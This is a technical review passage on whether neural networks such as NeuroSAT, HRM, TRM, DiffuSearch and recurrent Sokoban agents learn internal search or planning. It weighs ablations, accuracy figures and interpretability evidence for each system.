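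Selsam and colleagues conclude that neural networks can learn to perform discrete search on their own. This is convincing if search means looking until a solution is found. It is less clear that NeuroSAT compares alternatives, since the clusters show the final solution but not whether the network considered and rejected others. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) reports that NeuroSAT learned the concept of support. A literal supports a clause if it is the only true literal in that clause. Local search programs, which repeatedly change one variable in a complete assignment, use support to avoid making true clauses false.

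The training data matter as much as the repetition. Selsam and colleagues trained the same design on formulas in which every contradiction was one of three small patterns. The network was 100% accurate, apparently because it had memorized the patterns.

### Two looped networks for hard Sudoku

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, applied repeated computation to Sudoku. Their network, HRM, has 27 million parameters and two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own state. In each cycle, the low-level module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the high-level state, and then the high-level module updates its state once. After two cycles, which form one segment, an output head reads a complete grid from the high-level state. HRM runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the final states of the previous one, so it applies up to 384 layers in sequence,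 reusing the same eight.

During training, the program compares the grid with the solution after every segment, a method called deep supervision. Another output learns when to stop, based on whether the grid is correct.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 puzzles and their solutions, along with shuffled versions of the same puzzles. The puzzles are so hard that a fast solver backtracks an average of 22 times on each. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. An ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same size solved none, and it solved only 16.9% when trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

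*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design to a single two-layer network with 5 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a current answer and a separate working state. In each cycle, it updates the working state six times and then the answer once, and it runs three cycles per segment. It solved 87.4% of the same test puzzles. The table shows the results of changing one part of the design.

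| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two kinds of update | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with half as many working-state updates | 79.5% |
| Two cycles of two working-state updates | 73.7% |
| Answer and working state combined | 71.9% |
| Training only through the last updates | 56.5% |

The last row had the largest effect. To save memory, HRM's training adjusts only the last update of each module and treats the earlier ones as given. This approximation is justified if the state has reached a fixed point, where further updates would leave it unchanged. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that HRM is unlikely to reach one in so few updates, and trained TRM through a whole cycle instead.

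Repetition helped more than extra layers, but only up to a point. A version of TRM with four cycles of eight working-state updates solved 84.2%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small networks do better because they overfit less on 1,000 puzzles. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) measured TRM at 83.6%, averaged over three training runs.

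HRM's division into two modules also seems to matter little. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that a recurrent transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on these puzzles.

### Reasoning or guessing

Wang and colleagues read out grids from HRM's state between updates and saw digits appear, break the rules and change again. They thought this resembled depth-first search with backtracking, but left open whether it was. Any process that revises a grid would change its digits, so the changes alone don't show backtracking.

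Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that HRM is closer to guessing. Its average error over many puzzles fell smoothly from one segment to the next, but on single puzzles the error often stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once, or never dropped. In some of the failures, the state had settled at a fixed point that gave a wrong grid. Ren and Liu measured the conflicts around one such point by counting repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. The states between it and the solution gave grids with slightly more conflicts, so the network would have had to pass through worse grids to reach the solution.

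HRM even failed on some puzzles with a single empty cell. On nearly complete puzzles, it reached and kept the correct grid only about 75% of the time. The training set contained only hard puzzles, and adding partly solved copies removed these failures. The failures are therefore better evidence of a gap in the training data than of a limit on what a looped network can learn.

If HRM guesses, more attempts should help. Ren and Liu gave it several versions of each puzzle with the digits renamed and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A backtracking solver might try the renamed digits in a different order, but it would still reach the solution every time. When they also used ten copies of the network from different points in training and added the partly solved puzzles, accuracy reached 96.9%. Other looped networks benefit in the same way.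 The network in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* makes random variations in its updates, and its accuracy rose from 86.6% with one run to 96.1% with many. (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists a recurrent diffusion network that reached 99.90%.)

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM differently, as gradually refining a solution while taking the rules into account. When they replaced its high-level state with one from another puzzle, the output moved towards that puzzle's digits and overwrote some of the clues. The state therefore contains a draft solution to a particular puzzle. Probes could predict with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a rule. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions the probes had found, the network's accuracy fell no more than when they removed random directions. The network may not use this information, or it may store it in several places, so removing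 these directions makes little difference.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Much of the evidence for gradual refinement comes from averages over puzzles, and an average will fall smoothly even if the network solves each puzzle suddenly, as long as it solves them at different times. Guessing is also part of ordinary Sudoku search. HRM can move from one complete grid to another, and it has an output that estimates whether the current grid is right. Neither study found HRM keeping a record of rejected grids or comparing several candidates. On this evidence, HRM behaves most like a local search that keeps revising one attempt and can get stuck. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that HRM minimizes the number of conflicts. It would have to minimize that, or something similar, to count as a mesa-optimizer.

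Whatever procedure HRM learned also depends on the size of the grid. According to *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), an HRM trained on ordinary Sudoku solved none of the 4-by-4 puzzles it was tested on and could not handle 16-by-16 ones. This may be partly because its input format has fixed positions and a separate token for each digit, whereas NeuroSAT has neither.

Repetition mattered less in mazes. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's routes had mostly settled after the first high-level update. Wang and colleagues saw several routes appear together before the blocked ones disappeared. A parallel method such as path-merging would need few repetitions, though neither study identified the algorithm.

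### Drafting the next moves in chess

DiffuSearch, a chess network, repeatedly revises a draft of how the game might continue. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict Stockfish's move, the next three moves and the positions between them. Stockfish chose the moves for both players, so the draft approximates the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The training data include the moves Stockfish chose but none of the lines it rejected during its search.

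DiffuSearch is a masked diffusion model, so it learns to fill in hidden parts of the draft in any order. To choose a move, it starts with only the current position and predicts the rest of the draft at once. The program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, hides the others and runs the network again, for 20 rounds in total. Every part of the draft can attend to every other part, so a predicted reply can affect the current move.

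Ye and colleagues compared DiffuSearch with networks of the same design trained on the same games. The one-step policy predicts only the current move. The last two columns show how often each player chose Stockfish's move.

| Player | Elo, 10,000 games | Elo, 100,000 games | Matches, 10,000 games | Matches, 100,000 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step policy | 1075 | 1467 | 22.1% | 36.6% |
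| One-step policy with MCTS, 100 rounds | 1186 | 1469 | 27.3% | 38.1% |
| Action-value network | 1294 | 1521 | 31.5% | 39.8% |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 | 41.3% | 48.7% |

DiffuSearch's gain over the one-step policy is large, but its win over tree search is less impressive than it looks, because the tree search was barely helping. When both had trained on 100,000 games, the network that evaluated positions for MCTS played worse by itself than the one-step policy, and search added only two Elo points to its rating. Search added hundreds of points to the well-trained Leela network in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues.

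Several results suggest that the drafts contribute to the choice of move. An ordinary transformer trained to write the same sequences from left to right matched Stockfish only 27.4% of the time. It writes the current move first, so its later predictions can't affect that move. DiffuSearch also needed at least two layers to beat the one-step policy and improved steadily with more, while the one-step policy did not. Extra layers give the parts of the draft more chances to influence each other. In ChessBench, the gains from depth stopped at about 16 layers.

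The most informative test changed the futures in the training data, using 10,000 games:

| Future in the training data | Matches Stockfish's move |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

About 90% of the gain remains when the later moves are random. This is evidence against the idea that DiffuSearch works mainly by examining a strong continuation, because random replies are little help in judging the first move. But the first position in the draft still results from Stockfish's move, so the network may have learned to represent the board after its own move and judge that position. Or it may have learned more about how pieces move.

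The drafts were unreliable for later moves. With 10,000 training games, nearly all the first moves were legal, but only about half of the fourth moves were. Training on more games made the drafts much more accurate.

Ye and colleagues call this implicit search. But each run produces only one line of play, which is evidence that the network looks ahead, not that it compares alternatives. Their ablations also changed what the network learned. A more direct test would leave a trained network unchanged, write a false reply into its draft and check whether its current move changes.

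### Plans learned from reward

Researchers have done this kind of test on networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These networks are recurrent, so they repeat the same computation, but they learned by reinforcement learning and never saw a planner's moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans in one such agent. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent became able to benefit from extra computation. The researchers describe the agent's planning method as similar to a bidirectional search, working from both ends of the route in parallel.

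Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some channels of its internal state each correspond to a direction. A high value in the "left" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box left when the box is there. The network's convolutions extend these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, one square at a time. If a plan meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which is a form of backtracking and lets another route replace it. This account is much more specific than any given for HRM.

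The Sokoban agents show that a network can learn to plan without imitating a planner. If researchers find a plan inside a network that was trained to imitate one, they can't assume that the imitation produced it, because the task and the repeated layers might have been enough. Imitation could still make planning easier to learn, since every example comes with a correct answer.

The comparison cannot show whether imitation would have produced the same mechanism. An agent that learns from reward has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, while an imitating network usually trains on states that someone else selected. The Sokoban networks also use convolutions, which suit a game where each push moves a box to a neighbouring square. HRM differs from them in task, architecture and training, any of which could explain why its internal state has been harder to interpret. A better comparison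 would be to train the same recurrent network on optimal solutions to the same Sokoban levels and check whether the path channels still appear.
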